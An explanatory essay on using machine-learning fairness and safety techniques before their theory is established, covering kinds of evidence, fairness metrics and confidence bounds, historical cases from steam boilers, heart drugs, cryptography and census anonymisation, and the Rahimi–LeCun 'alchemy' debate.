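# Deploying fairness and safety techniques in machine learning before their theory is established

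## What does it mean for the theory of a technique to be established?

In machine learning, a program derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use such programs to decide whom to lend to, treat first or investigate, and companies build public chatbots with the same method. Fairness research studies systems that treat some people worse than others without good reason. Safety research studies systems that cause harm, whether by accident or because someone intends it. Both fields have produced many techniques, which developers mostly adopted because they did well in tests. Few came with a theorem about when they work, and many still lack an agreed explanation of why they do.

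A fairness technique is a change to data, training or outputs meant to reduce unjustified differences in how a system treats groups or individuals. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to pick applications for a fraud check, and the model picks one group's applications far more often than another's. The office can retrain the model, giving extra weight to past cases in the training data where applicants from the group picked more often turned out to be honest.

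A safety technique is a training method, filter, test or monitor meant to keep a system from causing harm. A simple example is a second model that checks each of a chatbot's answers before the user sees it and blocks the ones it scores as dangerous.

Fairness and safety techniques take little effort to try. A developer runs the changed system on a test set, sees the gap between groups shrink or the dangerous answers disappear, and deploys it. If test results are the only evidence that the technique works, it is a heuristic technique.

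### Three meanings of "theory"

Someone who objects that a technique "has no theory" may be missing any of three things.

One kind of established theory is a guarantee, which is a theorem that a stated property holds, always or with a stated probability, if listed assumptions are true. For some neural networks, software tools can prove local robustness, which means that no change to the input below a set size will alter the output. They can also prove statements about which outputs follow from which inputs. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives the example of ACAS Xu, a family of networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding in mid-air.

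Establishing the theory of a technique can also mean explaining why it works. A useful explanation identifies the mechanism, so an engineer can predict where the technique will stop working.

The last is a reason to believe that the metric tracks the outcome people care about. Almost every test score is a surrogate measure, an easily measured quantity that stands in for that outcome. Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a measure reflects what it is meant to measure. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that accompanies an open-source library of fairness tools, borrows the term and gives the example of using care costs to measure how much a patient benefits. If hospitals spend less on one group's patients at the same level of illness, a model could predict costs perfectly for everyone and still direct help to the wrong people.

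A technique can have a guarantee, a link to the outcome or an explanation, and lack the other two. A proof of local robustness soundly guarantees that a network's output stays fixed under a given set of changes to its input. In computer vision, these are usually small mathematical perturbations of the image, but the *Science of Safe AI* participants pointed out that the changes that cause problems for real cameras come from rain, fog and people altering the scene. The guarantee is therefore only weakly linked to the outcome. It may also explain little, since the proof can leave open what the network has learned to look for.

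Filtering the training data of a language model has a plausible mechanism and encouraging evidence behind it, but no theorem. Developers remove texts about, say, biological hazards before training, and the intuitive explanation is that a model cannot repeat what it never read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement to which more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff contributed, reports that O'Brien and colleagues found such filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than techniques applied after training did. It also reports that nobody yet understands which kinds of capability the filtering works for.

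A technique can also have a good metric but no explanation of how it works. In an "uplift study", researchers give some people access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare how well both groups do at a task such as planning an attack. The difference, or uplift, is a much closer measure of the feared outcome than a count of refused questions. A safeguard that reliably lowered the uplift would be useful even if nobody could explain how it did so.

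The theory of a technique is established when the technique has a guarantee, an accepted explanation, or both, and the conditions under which it stops working are known. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, and data filtering does not yet meet it. A technique with established theory can still improve a metric that matters to nobody, because this definition does not require the metric to be sound. The link between metric and outcome therefore needs a separate argument every time.

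### From a benchmark score to a checked theorem

Most techniques have some support but no established theory. From weakest to strongest, that support can be a benchmark result, a test by a motivated critic, a field trial, a theorem under assumptions, or a theorem whose assumptions someone has checked where the technique is used.

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a scoring rule, so anyone can rerun it. But the score depends on the format of the test as well as on the system. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the measured safety of language models differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more generally that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than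 300,000 real interactions.

A motivated critic is someone who gains by breaking the technique, such as a hired "red team" of attackers, a rival laboratory or a hacker after a bounty. Unlike a benchmark, a critic adapts to the technique being tested. In one large competition, attackers found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in commercial use. A technique that withstands such attacks deserves more trust than one that only scores well on a benchmark. Still, the worst behaviour that critics find is only a lower bound on the worst that is possible, and an attack may fail just because the attacker had a small budget.

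In a field trial, people use the technique on real cases, and researchers compare the results with what happens without it. The *Singapore Consensus* (first edition, 2025) recommended following the model of drug trials, which begin with limited, controlled tests and expand gradually to uncover side effects. Field trials can reveal problems that no tester thought to look for, and they can measure the outcome itself where a benchmark measures only a surrogate. However, each trial covers only one place and period, and a small trial will usually miss a rare failure.

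A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. For example, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that, after a round of testing, the next case will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen. The developer runs the system on a series of inputs, and a checking procedure determines whether each output contains a failure and whether existing records already cover that kind. The bound comes from this history of results. It requires independent inputs, a checking procedure that identifies failures, and a record in which adding a failure never turns a known kind back into an unknown one. These assumptions may not hold in real use; for instance, inputs are not independent when people copy a trick from each other's posts.

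The strongest support comes from checking whether such assumptions hold where the system will run. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a way to do part of this. Engineers divide the situations the system may encounter into classes and model how often each class will occur in use. They then compare those frequencies with the mix in the existing tests and re-weight the test results to match the modelled frequencies. These frequencies are estimates and can be wrong, but modelling them lets others inspect the claim that the tests resemble real use.

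It is debatable whether a theorem with unchecked assumptions should rank above a field trial. If the assumptions fail where the technique is used, the theorem provides no support there, and even a modest field trial is better evidence. The argument for the ranking is that a theorem's assumptions are listed and can be checked, whereas nobody can list everything that a successful trial depended on.

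*Science of Safe AI* (2025) is fairly pessimistic about how strong a guarantee current AI systems can be given. Testing and simulation provide no formal guarantees, and testers lack good measures of how much of the possible behaviour they have covered. Formal verification, meaning machine-checked proof that a system meets a precise specification, does provide guarantees, but it scales badly. It also often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because there is usually no formula for them. One can specify "turn left if the other aircraft is closer than this", but hardly "do not give harmful advice". Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but they rest on assumptions about the inputs and can easily fail when the cases a system meets in use differ from those it was built or tested on (distribution shift).

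The *Singapore Consensus* described formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but said that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, and that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated both judgements almost word for word fifteen months later. So the two kinds of theorem mostly cannot yet be proved about the overall behaviour of a large chatbot. Proof is a more realistic aim for smaller things, such as a compact network, a piece of code or the sandbox that confines an AI agent.

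### Three fairness metrics

For fairness techniques, the evidence is usually a difference in some rate between groups, and the choice of rate matters a lot. Here are invented results for the benefits office, with 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. "Flagged" means the model picked the application for a fraud check.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent and flagged (true positives) | 150 | 75 |
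| Fraudulent but not flagged (false negatives) | 50 | 25 |
| Honest but flagged (false positives) | 80 | 90 |
| Honest and not flagged (true negatives) | 720 | 810 |
| Flagging rate | 23% | 16.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 65% | 45% |

A model has equal flagging rates when it flags the same share of each group. Fairlearn calls this demographic parity and defines it as the prediction being statistically independent of group membership. The model in the table does not meet this criterion, since it flags 230 of 1,000 people in group A and 165 of 1,000 in group B.

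The false positive rate is the share of honest applicants that the model flags. It is 80/800 in group A and 90/900 in group B, or 10% in both. The model also catches the same share of actual fraud in both groups, 75%. A model that meets both conditions satisfies what Fairlearn calls equalized odds, which means that once it is known whether a person is honest, knowing their group does not help predict whether the model will flag them.

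Precision is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged correctly, which is 150/230 in group A and 75/165 in group B. By this metric, the model treats group B much worse. More than half of the people it sends to a fraud check in that group are honest.

The false positive rate measures an honest applicant's risk of a needless investigation, while precision measures how much an investigator can trust a flag. In the table, the groups compare differently on these two measures because the base rate (the share of a group that truly has the property being predicted) is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general equalise all such measures across groups at once. All of these numbers also depend on the office knowing who committed fraud. If its records contain only the fraud that past investigators happened to find, "should be flagged" is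 itself a surrogate measure.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the developer of the chatbot filter sends it 3,000 dangerous answers and it blocks every one. How often might it still fail?

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 0.001$. A higher failure rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. Statisticians approximate this bound as $3/n$ for $n$ trials, a shortcut called the "rule of three". A filter with a 0.1% failure rate would still let through about 1,000 of every million dangerous answers.

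Public test suites for AI systems are mostly too small even for this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied the calculation to eight of them. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so seeing no harmful outputs bounds the harm rate at 0.14%. A model that produces a harmful output once in a thousand trials has a 73.1% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. However, seven of the eight suites are large enough to test for more frequent failures, since bounding the rate at 1% takes 299 prompts.

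The bound also holds only for cases like those tested. Suppose 2,900 of the 3,000 dangerous answers were in English and 100 in other languages, but in use 30% will be in other languages. With no failures in 100 trials, the failure rate for other languages is bounded at only about 3%, so those answers alone could bring the overall rate to about 0.9%, nine times the bound calculated from all 3,000. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 answers are really 30 answers in a hundred paraphrases each, the evidence may be worth little more than 30 trials, which would raise the bound to roughly 10%. Finally, the bound assumes random sampling, but an attacker who finds one of the remaining gaps will use it repeatedly.

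The other calculation concerns fairness. The benefits office tests a new model on 1,000 people from each group, and it flags 12% of one and 10% of the other. Is a 2-point gap small enough to accept? Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ independent cases is likely to lie from the true rate $p$:

$$P(|\hat{p}-p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

To be 95% confident about both groups together, the office can ask for 97.5% confidence in each. With $n = 1000$, the right-hand side equals 0.025 when $t$ is about 0.047, or 4.7 points either side of each group's rate. Because the two errors can be in opposite directions, the observed 2-point gap is compatible with a true gap of about 11 points, and also with a gap of about 7 points the other way. In the second case, the office is wrong about which group the model flags more.

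These margins are cautious because the inequality holds whatever the true rates are. Applying it directly to the difference gives a margin of 6.1 points either side of the observed gap instead of 9.4, and the usual normal approximation, which takes into account that both rates are low, gives about 2.7. Even with the narrowest margin, the true gap could be zero or more than twice the one the office observed.

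The required sample size grows quickly as the margin shrinks. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses the same inequality to calculate that estimating one group's rate to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes 184 cases. Narrowing each of the office's two margins to one point would take about 22,000 people per group. These figures are for flagging rates, which use everyone in the sample. Precision uses only the flagged people, 230 and 165 in the table above, so its margins are wider, at about 10 and 12 points.

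Experiments show the same instability. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023), researchers trained models to predict people's occupations from samples of different sizes and compared how often the models correctly identified male and female surgeons. Most of the small samples gave a gap in one direction, but some gave a gap in the other. With the smallest samples, of 10,000 observations, the model classed only 41 people in the test set as surgeons.

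Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, concluded that the bias datasets of the time were too small to settle any but the most egregious cases. In one example, a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to is 5% more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. To call that system biased with 95% confidence, a researcher would have needed a dataset 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, then the largest available. Ethayarajh proposed reporting a confidence interval with every bias score, so that people don't call a system biased or unbiased when the evidence supports neither claim.

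## What happened in other fields when practice ran ahead of theory?

Engineers, doctors, cryptographers and statisticians have relied on techniques that seemed to work before anyone could explain them or say when they would fail, and enough time has passed to see the results. Anesthesia has spared surgical patients pain since the 1840s, though its mechanism is still partly unknown. But in the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that made their heartbeats look healthier but also more than doubled their risk of dying.

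### Steam boilers

People who defend practice without theory often cite the steam engine, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun did when another researcher compared machine learning to alchemy. Engineers did build steam engines before thermodynamics existed, but they also built the engines' boilers before anyone understood why boilers explode.

James Watt's engines of the late eighteenth century ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt opposed it because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines, and steamboats soon used them. In an essay reprinted in the IEEE *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, writes that engineers quickly learned how steam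 acts in the cylinder and how strong the engine's materials were, but learned much less about how pressure builds up in a boiler, what corrosion does to it, or why it bursts. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

Engineers tried to prevent boiler explosions with two devices. A safety valve let steam out when the pressure got too high. A fusible plug, made of metal with a low melting point, was meant to melt when the boiler overheated and release steam or trigger an alarm. According to Leveson, explosions kept increasing because engineers did not understand boilers and so could not fix them. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson later concluded from this case that when a technology gets ahead of its science, accidents always increase until scientists and engineers catch up.

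Whether boilers fit this rule depends on whether one counts total explosions or explosions per mile travelled. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Their figures imply that explosions quadrupled, from 17 in 1825–29 to 68 in 1847–51. But the distance travelled grew about seventeenfold, so explosions per mile fell by more than three quarters.

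This fall does not show that valves and plugs worked, because much else changed at the same time. Langlois and colleagues credit many small improvements by boilermakers and mechanics, and suggest that crews may have had better training and supervision as fewer owners shared each boat. They did not have a comparison of similar boats with and without the devices. Crews also overrode the devices. Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008) describes engineers who stacked heavy wrenches on the safety valve to hold it shut when they wanted more power. By 1855 the Treasury Department had installed a "safety guard", which used a fusible metal to warn of overheating, on hundreds of steamboats, and engineers tied this down too. Bernhardt concludes that nobody can now properly assess whether the guard worked, because the conditions of the original tests are unknown.

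The best evidence on the devices came from the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. In 1830, after an explosion aboard the *Helen McGregor* killed perhaps 60 people, the Treasury paid the institute to find out why boilers explode. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, this was the first federal funding of private research. The investigators found that steam pressure could force some of the metals out of the fusible alloys that French law required on steamboats, and what remained no longer melted when it should. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, proposed enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, where heat would reach it but pressure would not.

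The institute also disproved two popular theories of explosions. One was that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. The other was that water hitting overheated metal flashed into steam at enormous pressure. When the investigators injected water into a hot boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more. They burst boilers in an abandoned quarry and found that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. They also found that metal with no water against it weakens as it repeatedly heats and cools.

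The last finding helps explain why steamboats mostly exploded at or near docks. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew kept making steam to save time. The water level fell and the exposed metal overheated. Boatmen knew that low water came before explosions, but not why. A safety valve is little help here, since a weakened boiler can burst at a pressure too low to open the valve. Pumps that kept running at the dock dealt with the cause, and boat owners widely adopted them in the years before 1852.

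The institute's findings were slow to make boats safer. It printed only 500 separate copies of its 1836 report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati. The law required inspections twice a year but set no criteria for them, and the inspectors' only income was the $5 that owners paid for each inspection. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no significant effect.

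A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test every passenger steamboat's boilers once a year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. It also required a safety valve in a locked case and let inspectors license engineers and pilots. Over the next eight years, explosions per mile averaged a little over a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend. The new pumps and other changes of the time may account for some of the drop. But rerunning the analysis as if the law had begun in 1848 or 1850 showed no significant effect, which supports the view that the law itself helped reduce explosions.

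The water test checked whether a boiler could hold more pressure than it would face in normal use. Inspectors could therefore find a weak boiler before it killed anyone, without knowing why boilers explode. A Philadelphia committee had recommended pressure tests and locked valves decades earlier, but the state legislature ignored the recommendation. So part of the delay was political, and better theory would not have removed it. The same is true of the delay in regulating boilers on land, which the 1852 law did not cover. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States but only 14 in Britain, where the government had enforced high standards.

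### Medicine

Vaccination and anesthesia are among the best arguments for acting before the theory is established. Edward Jenner published his work on the smallpox vaccine in 1798, decades before germ theory. William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846, and researchers still debate exactly how general anesthetics cause unconsciousness. In both cases, doctors could directly observe the outcome they cared about instead of relying on a surrogate measure. They saw patients sleep through operations and vaccinated people stay well while smallpox spread through their town.

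Even so, both vaccination and anesthesia had failures that doctors took longer to notice. Some doctors passed vaccine from one person's arm to the next, and occasionally transmitted syphilis with it. Doctors knew by 1848 that chloroform, another early anesthetic, could kill a patient on the operating table, but they didn't recognise until the 1890s that it could also damage the liver and kill the patient days later.

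The heart drugs of the 1980s are a much worse case. People who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die if their hearts often produced extra beats. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable that these drugs would prevent sudden death. According to Wiki Journal Club, studies in the 1970s and 1980s tested whether suppressing the beats improved outcomes, but they were too small to be conclusive.

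The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987. Researchers first gave patients the drugs openly to find those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. The surrogate measure, extra heartbeats, had therefore already improved in every randomized patient before the comparison started.

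Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that the investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because they had increased deaths. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped it early for the same reason.

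An individual doctor could hardly have noticed that the drugs were increasing deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect two deaths a year with the drugs and one without, and neither number would look strange among people who had just had heart attacks. There was no milder warning sign either, since *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reported that nonlethal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were equally common in both groups.

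The trial's investigators also reported that they did not know why the drugs killed people. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye called the result especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from irregular heartbeats. The usual explanation today is that the drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart muscle, which in a damaged heart can start the dangerous rhythms they were supposed to prevent. But doctors did not need that explanation to stop prescribing the drugs to such patients, because the trial had measured deaths. Regulators still approve some drugs on surrogate measures, on condition that the company runs further trials.

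Vaccination is easier to remember than the treatments that did not work. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) provides a partial check on this bias. It reviews the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010, of which 363 tested an existing standard practice. The results contradicted the practice in 146 cases (40%), supported it in 138 (38%) and were inconclusive in 79 (22%). The contradicted practices included hormone therapy after menopause, which doctors had prescribed partly to protect women's hearts.

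The share of all medical practice that is wrong may be lower than 40%, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and a leading journal's editors may prefer surprising results. Still, these treatments were in ordinary use, and doctors' experience had not been enough to tell the good ones from the bad.

### Cryptography

In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that he often compares cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. Early designers trusted a cipher if they and their colleagues could not break it. The Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter of a message by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword, was reputed to be unbreakable for centuries. In 1863 Friedrich Kasiski published a general attack on it. When the same piece of text lines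 up with the same part of the keyword twice, the encrypted text repeats, and the distance between the repeats helps reveal the keyword's length.

Failures of encryption are also unusually easy to miss, because someone who breaks a cipher has a strong reason to keep it secret. British codebreakers read messages encrypted with the German Enigma machine during the Second World War, and the British government kept this secret until the 1970s.

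In 1949 Shannon published a proof that one cipher is perfectly secure, provided that the key is random, at least as long as the message and never reused. Such keys are impractical for most purposes. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a public channel, but their method is secure only if a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve, which nobody has proved. Cryptographers have since routinely stated such assumptions. They prove that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a particular problem, then invite everyone to try to solve it.

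SIKE, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers, shows how much this habit helps. It builds on SIDH, a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. SIDH uses elliptic curves and isogenies, which are maps from one such curve to another. Each of two people picks a secret isogeny from a public starting curve and publishes the curve it leads to. Finding the isogeny from the two curves alone appears to be very hard. But for both people to get the same key, each must also publish where their isogeny sends certain points of the starting curve.

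The best general attack on SIKE using an ordinary computer took about $\sqrt[4]{p}$ steps, where $p$ is a prime that sets the size of the problem. For SIKEp434, the version aimed at the lowest official security level, that is about $2^{108}$ steps, far more than anyone could run. On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of a competition the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was running to choose encryption standards that would resist quantum computers.

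Less than a month later, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH (Preliminary Version)*, broke SIKEp434 in about 62 minutes on one processor core. Its secret key can be written as 137 digits in base 3, so there are about $2^{217}$ possible keys. The extra points let an attacker guess the first digit or two and check the guess before going on to the next. The check uses a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997. The attacker computes a long chain of maps between surfaces. If the guess is right, the last surface splits into two elliptic curves, which almost never happens when the guess is wrong. The basic version of the attack takes a few hundred checks to find the whole key.

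Castryck and Decru had no full proof that their method would always be fast, but a working attack is enough to show that a scheme is insecure. Sutherland (2022) pointed out in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the attack took under five minutes to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

Stating the assumption had not prevented the failure, even with eleven years of study and a cash prize. Earlier attacks had hinted at the weakness. Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, list attacks on versions of SIDH with unbalanced parameters or reused keys that also exploited the extra points. But stating the assumption did make a quick diagnosis possible. By 4 August, Onuki (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, had explained that finding an isogeny was now easy when the extra points are public, but as hard as before from the two curves alone. Cryptographers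 therefore knew which other schemes might be vulnerable.

The damage was small for other reasons too. NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard, and companies that tried it on real traffic had generally paired it with an older method. In 2019, for example, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on web connections together with X25519, a widely used form of Diffie and Hellman's idea. Each method produced a secret, and the software derived the final key from both, so an attacker had to break both to read the traffic. After SIKE was broken, X25519 still protected these connections against ordinary computers.

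Companies added SIKE to X25519 because someone might record traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer, which could break X25519. When SIKE failed, the pairing kept X25519's existing protection but lost the added protection against quantum computers. Companies can replace SIKE in future connections, but they cannot protect traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

### Data anonymization

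Statistical agencies and companies often want to publish data about people without revealing who they are. For a long time, they removed names, blurred some details and relied on judgement that the result was safe. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, obtained hospital records that Massachusetts had released without names. She matched dates of birth, sexes and postcodes to a list of voters and found the records of the state's governor. A publisher can respond by removing more details, but it is hard to know when to stop, because a detail that seems harmless may identify someone when combined with a dataset the publisher has never seen.

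Publishing only totals and averages can still reveal data about individuals. Suppose three people live on a block, a man and two women. An agency publishes that the mean age of all three is 32, the median is 24, and the mean age of the women is 21. The three ages add up to 96 and the women's to 42, so the man is 54. He must be the oldest, so the median is the older woman's age, which makes the women 24 and 18. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved more generally that sufficiently accurate answers to enough questions allow someone to reconstruct almost an entire database.

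The US Census Bureau protected its 2010 census mainly by swapping some households between areas and publishing totals. Its researchers later used the published tables to reconstruct the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of every resident, about 309 million records. They reported that 46% of these records exactly matched a real one, or 71% if the age could be off by a year. By linking the records to commercial databases with names, they correctly identified 17% of the population, about 52 million people.

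Ruggles and Van Riper (2022) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the experiment had no control group. On a block with many residents, an invented person of random age and sex will often match somebody, and guessing the block's most common race will often be right. In their simulation, chance alone could account for most of the reported matches. Critics also pointed out that the bureau confirmed correct identifications using confidential records, which an outside attacker would not have.

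Abowd and colleagues (2023) responded with a stronger test in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. With ages grouped into 38 bands, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. They then looked at 3.4 million people on these blocks who differed from their neighbours in race or ethnicity, so that guessing the most common answer would fail. The attack was right for 95% of them.

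Arguably, the first experiment proved less than its headline numbers suggested, and the second largely answers the objection about chance. How much this matters is still in dispute. Neither experiment found anyone harmed by such an attack, and the bureau's remedy makes the figures for small areas less accurate.

That remedy is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It is a property of the method that produces the published figures, and it requires the method to include some randomness. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's record. A method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

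$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

Adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.1. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it is about 2.7, so someone who starts out 50% sure that a person's record is in the data can end up at most 73% sure.

An agency can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$ to the number of people over 80 on a block before publishing it. One person changes the true count by at most 1, and this much noise is enough to hide that change. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy but less accuracy. The average error is 1 person for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 10 people for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

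Unlike the older methods, this definition provides a guarantee that holds whatever else an attacker knows or later learns from new datasets, and it lets an agency track the total risk across releases. Two releases with parameters $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are together $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$-differentially private. Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing general conclusions that affect someone. For example, if a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not the smoker took part.

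A guarantee can also be too weak to mean much, even if the proof and the code are correct. For the 2020 census data that states use to draw voting districts, the Census Bureau used a slightly relaxed version of the definition with a total $\varepsilon$ of 19.61, which corresponds to a factor of over 300 million. The bureau divided this total among many statistics, so each has a much smaller share, but the worst-case guarantee for any one person is still very weak. Abowd and colleagues found that the 2020 method withstood their reconstruction attack, which is useful evidence but again comes from a test.

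### Which features separated the good outcomes from the bad?

One might expect practice without theory to turn out well when failures appear quickly, people can see them and trace them to the technique, and the harm is reversible. Here is how five of the cases compare.

| | Quick to appear | Visible | Traceable | Harm reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia, during surgery | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Rarely, if the patient dies |
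| Boiler valves and plugs | Sometimes | Yes | No, at first | No |
| Heart drugs | No, over months | No | Only in a trial | No |
| SIKE with an older method | No, after 11 years | Once published | Yes | Mostly |
| 2010 census tables | No, after years | No | Hardly | No |

Being able to trace a failure to its cause seems to have mattered more than how visible the failure was. Steamboat explosions were highly visible, but they continued for decades while engineers argued about whether hydrogen caused them. Surgeons could usually connect a death on the table with the anesthetic, and cryptographers could identify the exact problem that had become easy to solve. But doctors who prescribed the heart drugs could not connect a patient's death with the prescription, so they had no reason to stop.

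The importance of speed is harder to judge. SIKE took eleven years to fail but did little damage, mainly because a backup was protecting the same traffic. A backup is not one of the four features, but in this case it helped more than early warning would have.

People could stop using any technique in the table, but in most cases they could not undo the harm already done. Stopping early therefore matters most where the harm is permanent, and people can stop early only if they notice the failure.

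Five cases cannot prove much, particularly since they are famous and hindsight makes it easy to see what people should have noticed. There may also be techniques whose failures nobody has discovered, which no such table could include. Prasad and colleagues could count 146 reversals only because somebody had tested those practices.

The features also depend partly on what people do. Inspectors made weak boilers visible by testing them with water, and the CAST investigators made the deaths traceable by giving half the patients a placebo. Neither measure required explaining the failure, but somebody had to decide to look for it. The Census Bureau ran its reconstruction experiment only after publishing the 2010 tables, which it cannot take back.

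## What are the arguments for deploying early and for waiting?

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said that machine learning had become "alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reported that Rahimi credited alchemists with discovering medicines and learning to work metal and glass, but added that they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Machine-learning researchers had likewise built programs that recognised voices and beat people at Go, often without knowing why their methods worked. This worried Rahimi because such programs were starting to influence healthcare and elections.

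The next day Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and airplanes before they understood aerodynamics. He said this happens because theorists like simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

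LeCun also thought that insisting on theory had done harm. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and nobody could prove that these would lead to a good solution. According to LeCun, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs, despite plenty of evidence that neural networks worked. He compared this to looking for keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else.

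In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up the work, but added that "Math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that researchers could explain their insights to each other and newcomers could learn the field from small building blocks. Synced reports that LeCun liked the idea but warned that simple theorems about neural networks might not exist, just as there is no general formula for how three bodies move under gravity.

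Batch normalization, one of the examples in Rahimi's speech, rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a network during training. Google researchers introduced it in 2015, and it soon became standard because networks trained much faster with it. The usual explanation was that each layer's inputs keep shifting while earlier layers learn, and that batch normalization reduces this shift. In 2018, researchers at MIT tested this with a simple experiment. They added random noise after the rescaling, so that the inputs shifted more than they would have without batch normalization. The networks still trained almost as fast, so the usual explanation was apparently wrong.

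Both men could cite this case. As LeCun would expect, engineers got three years of use out of a technique that nobody had correctly explained. But researchers repeated the explanation for those three years without checking it, even though an experiment that took little effort was enough to refute it.

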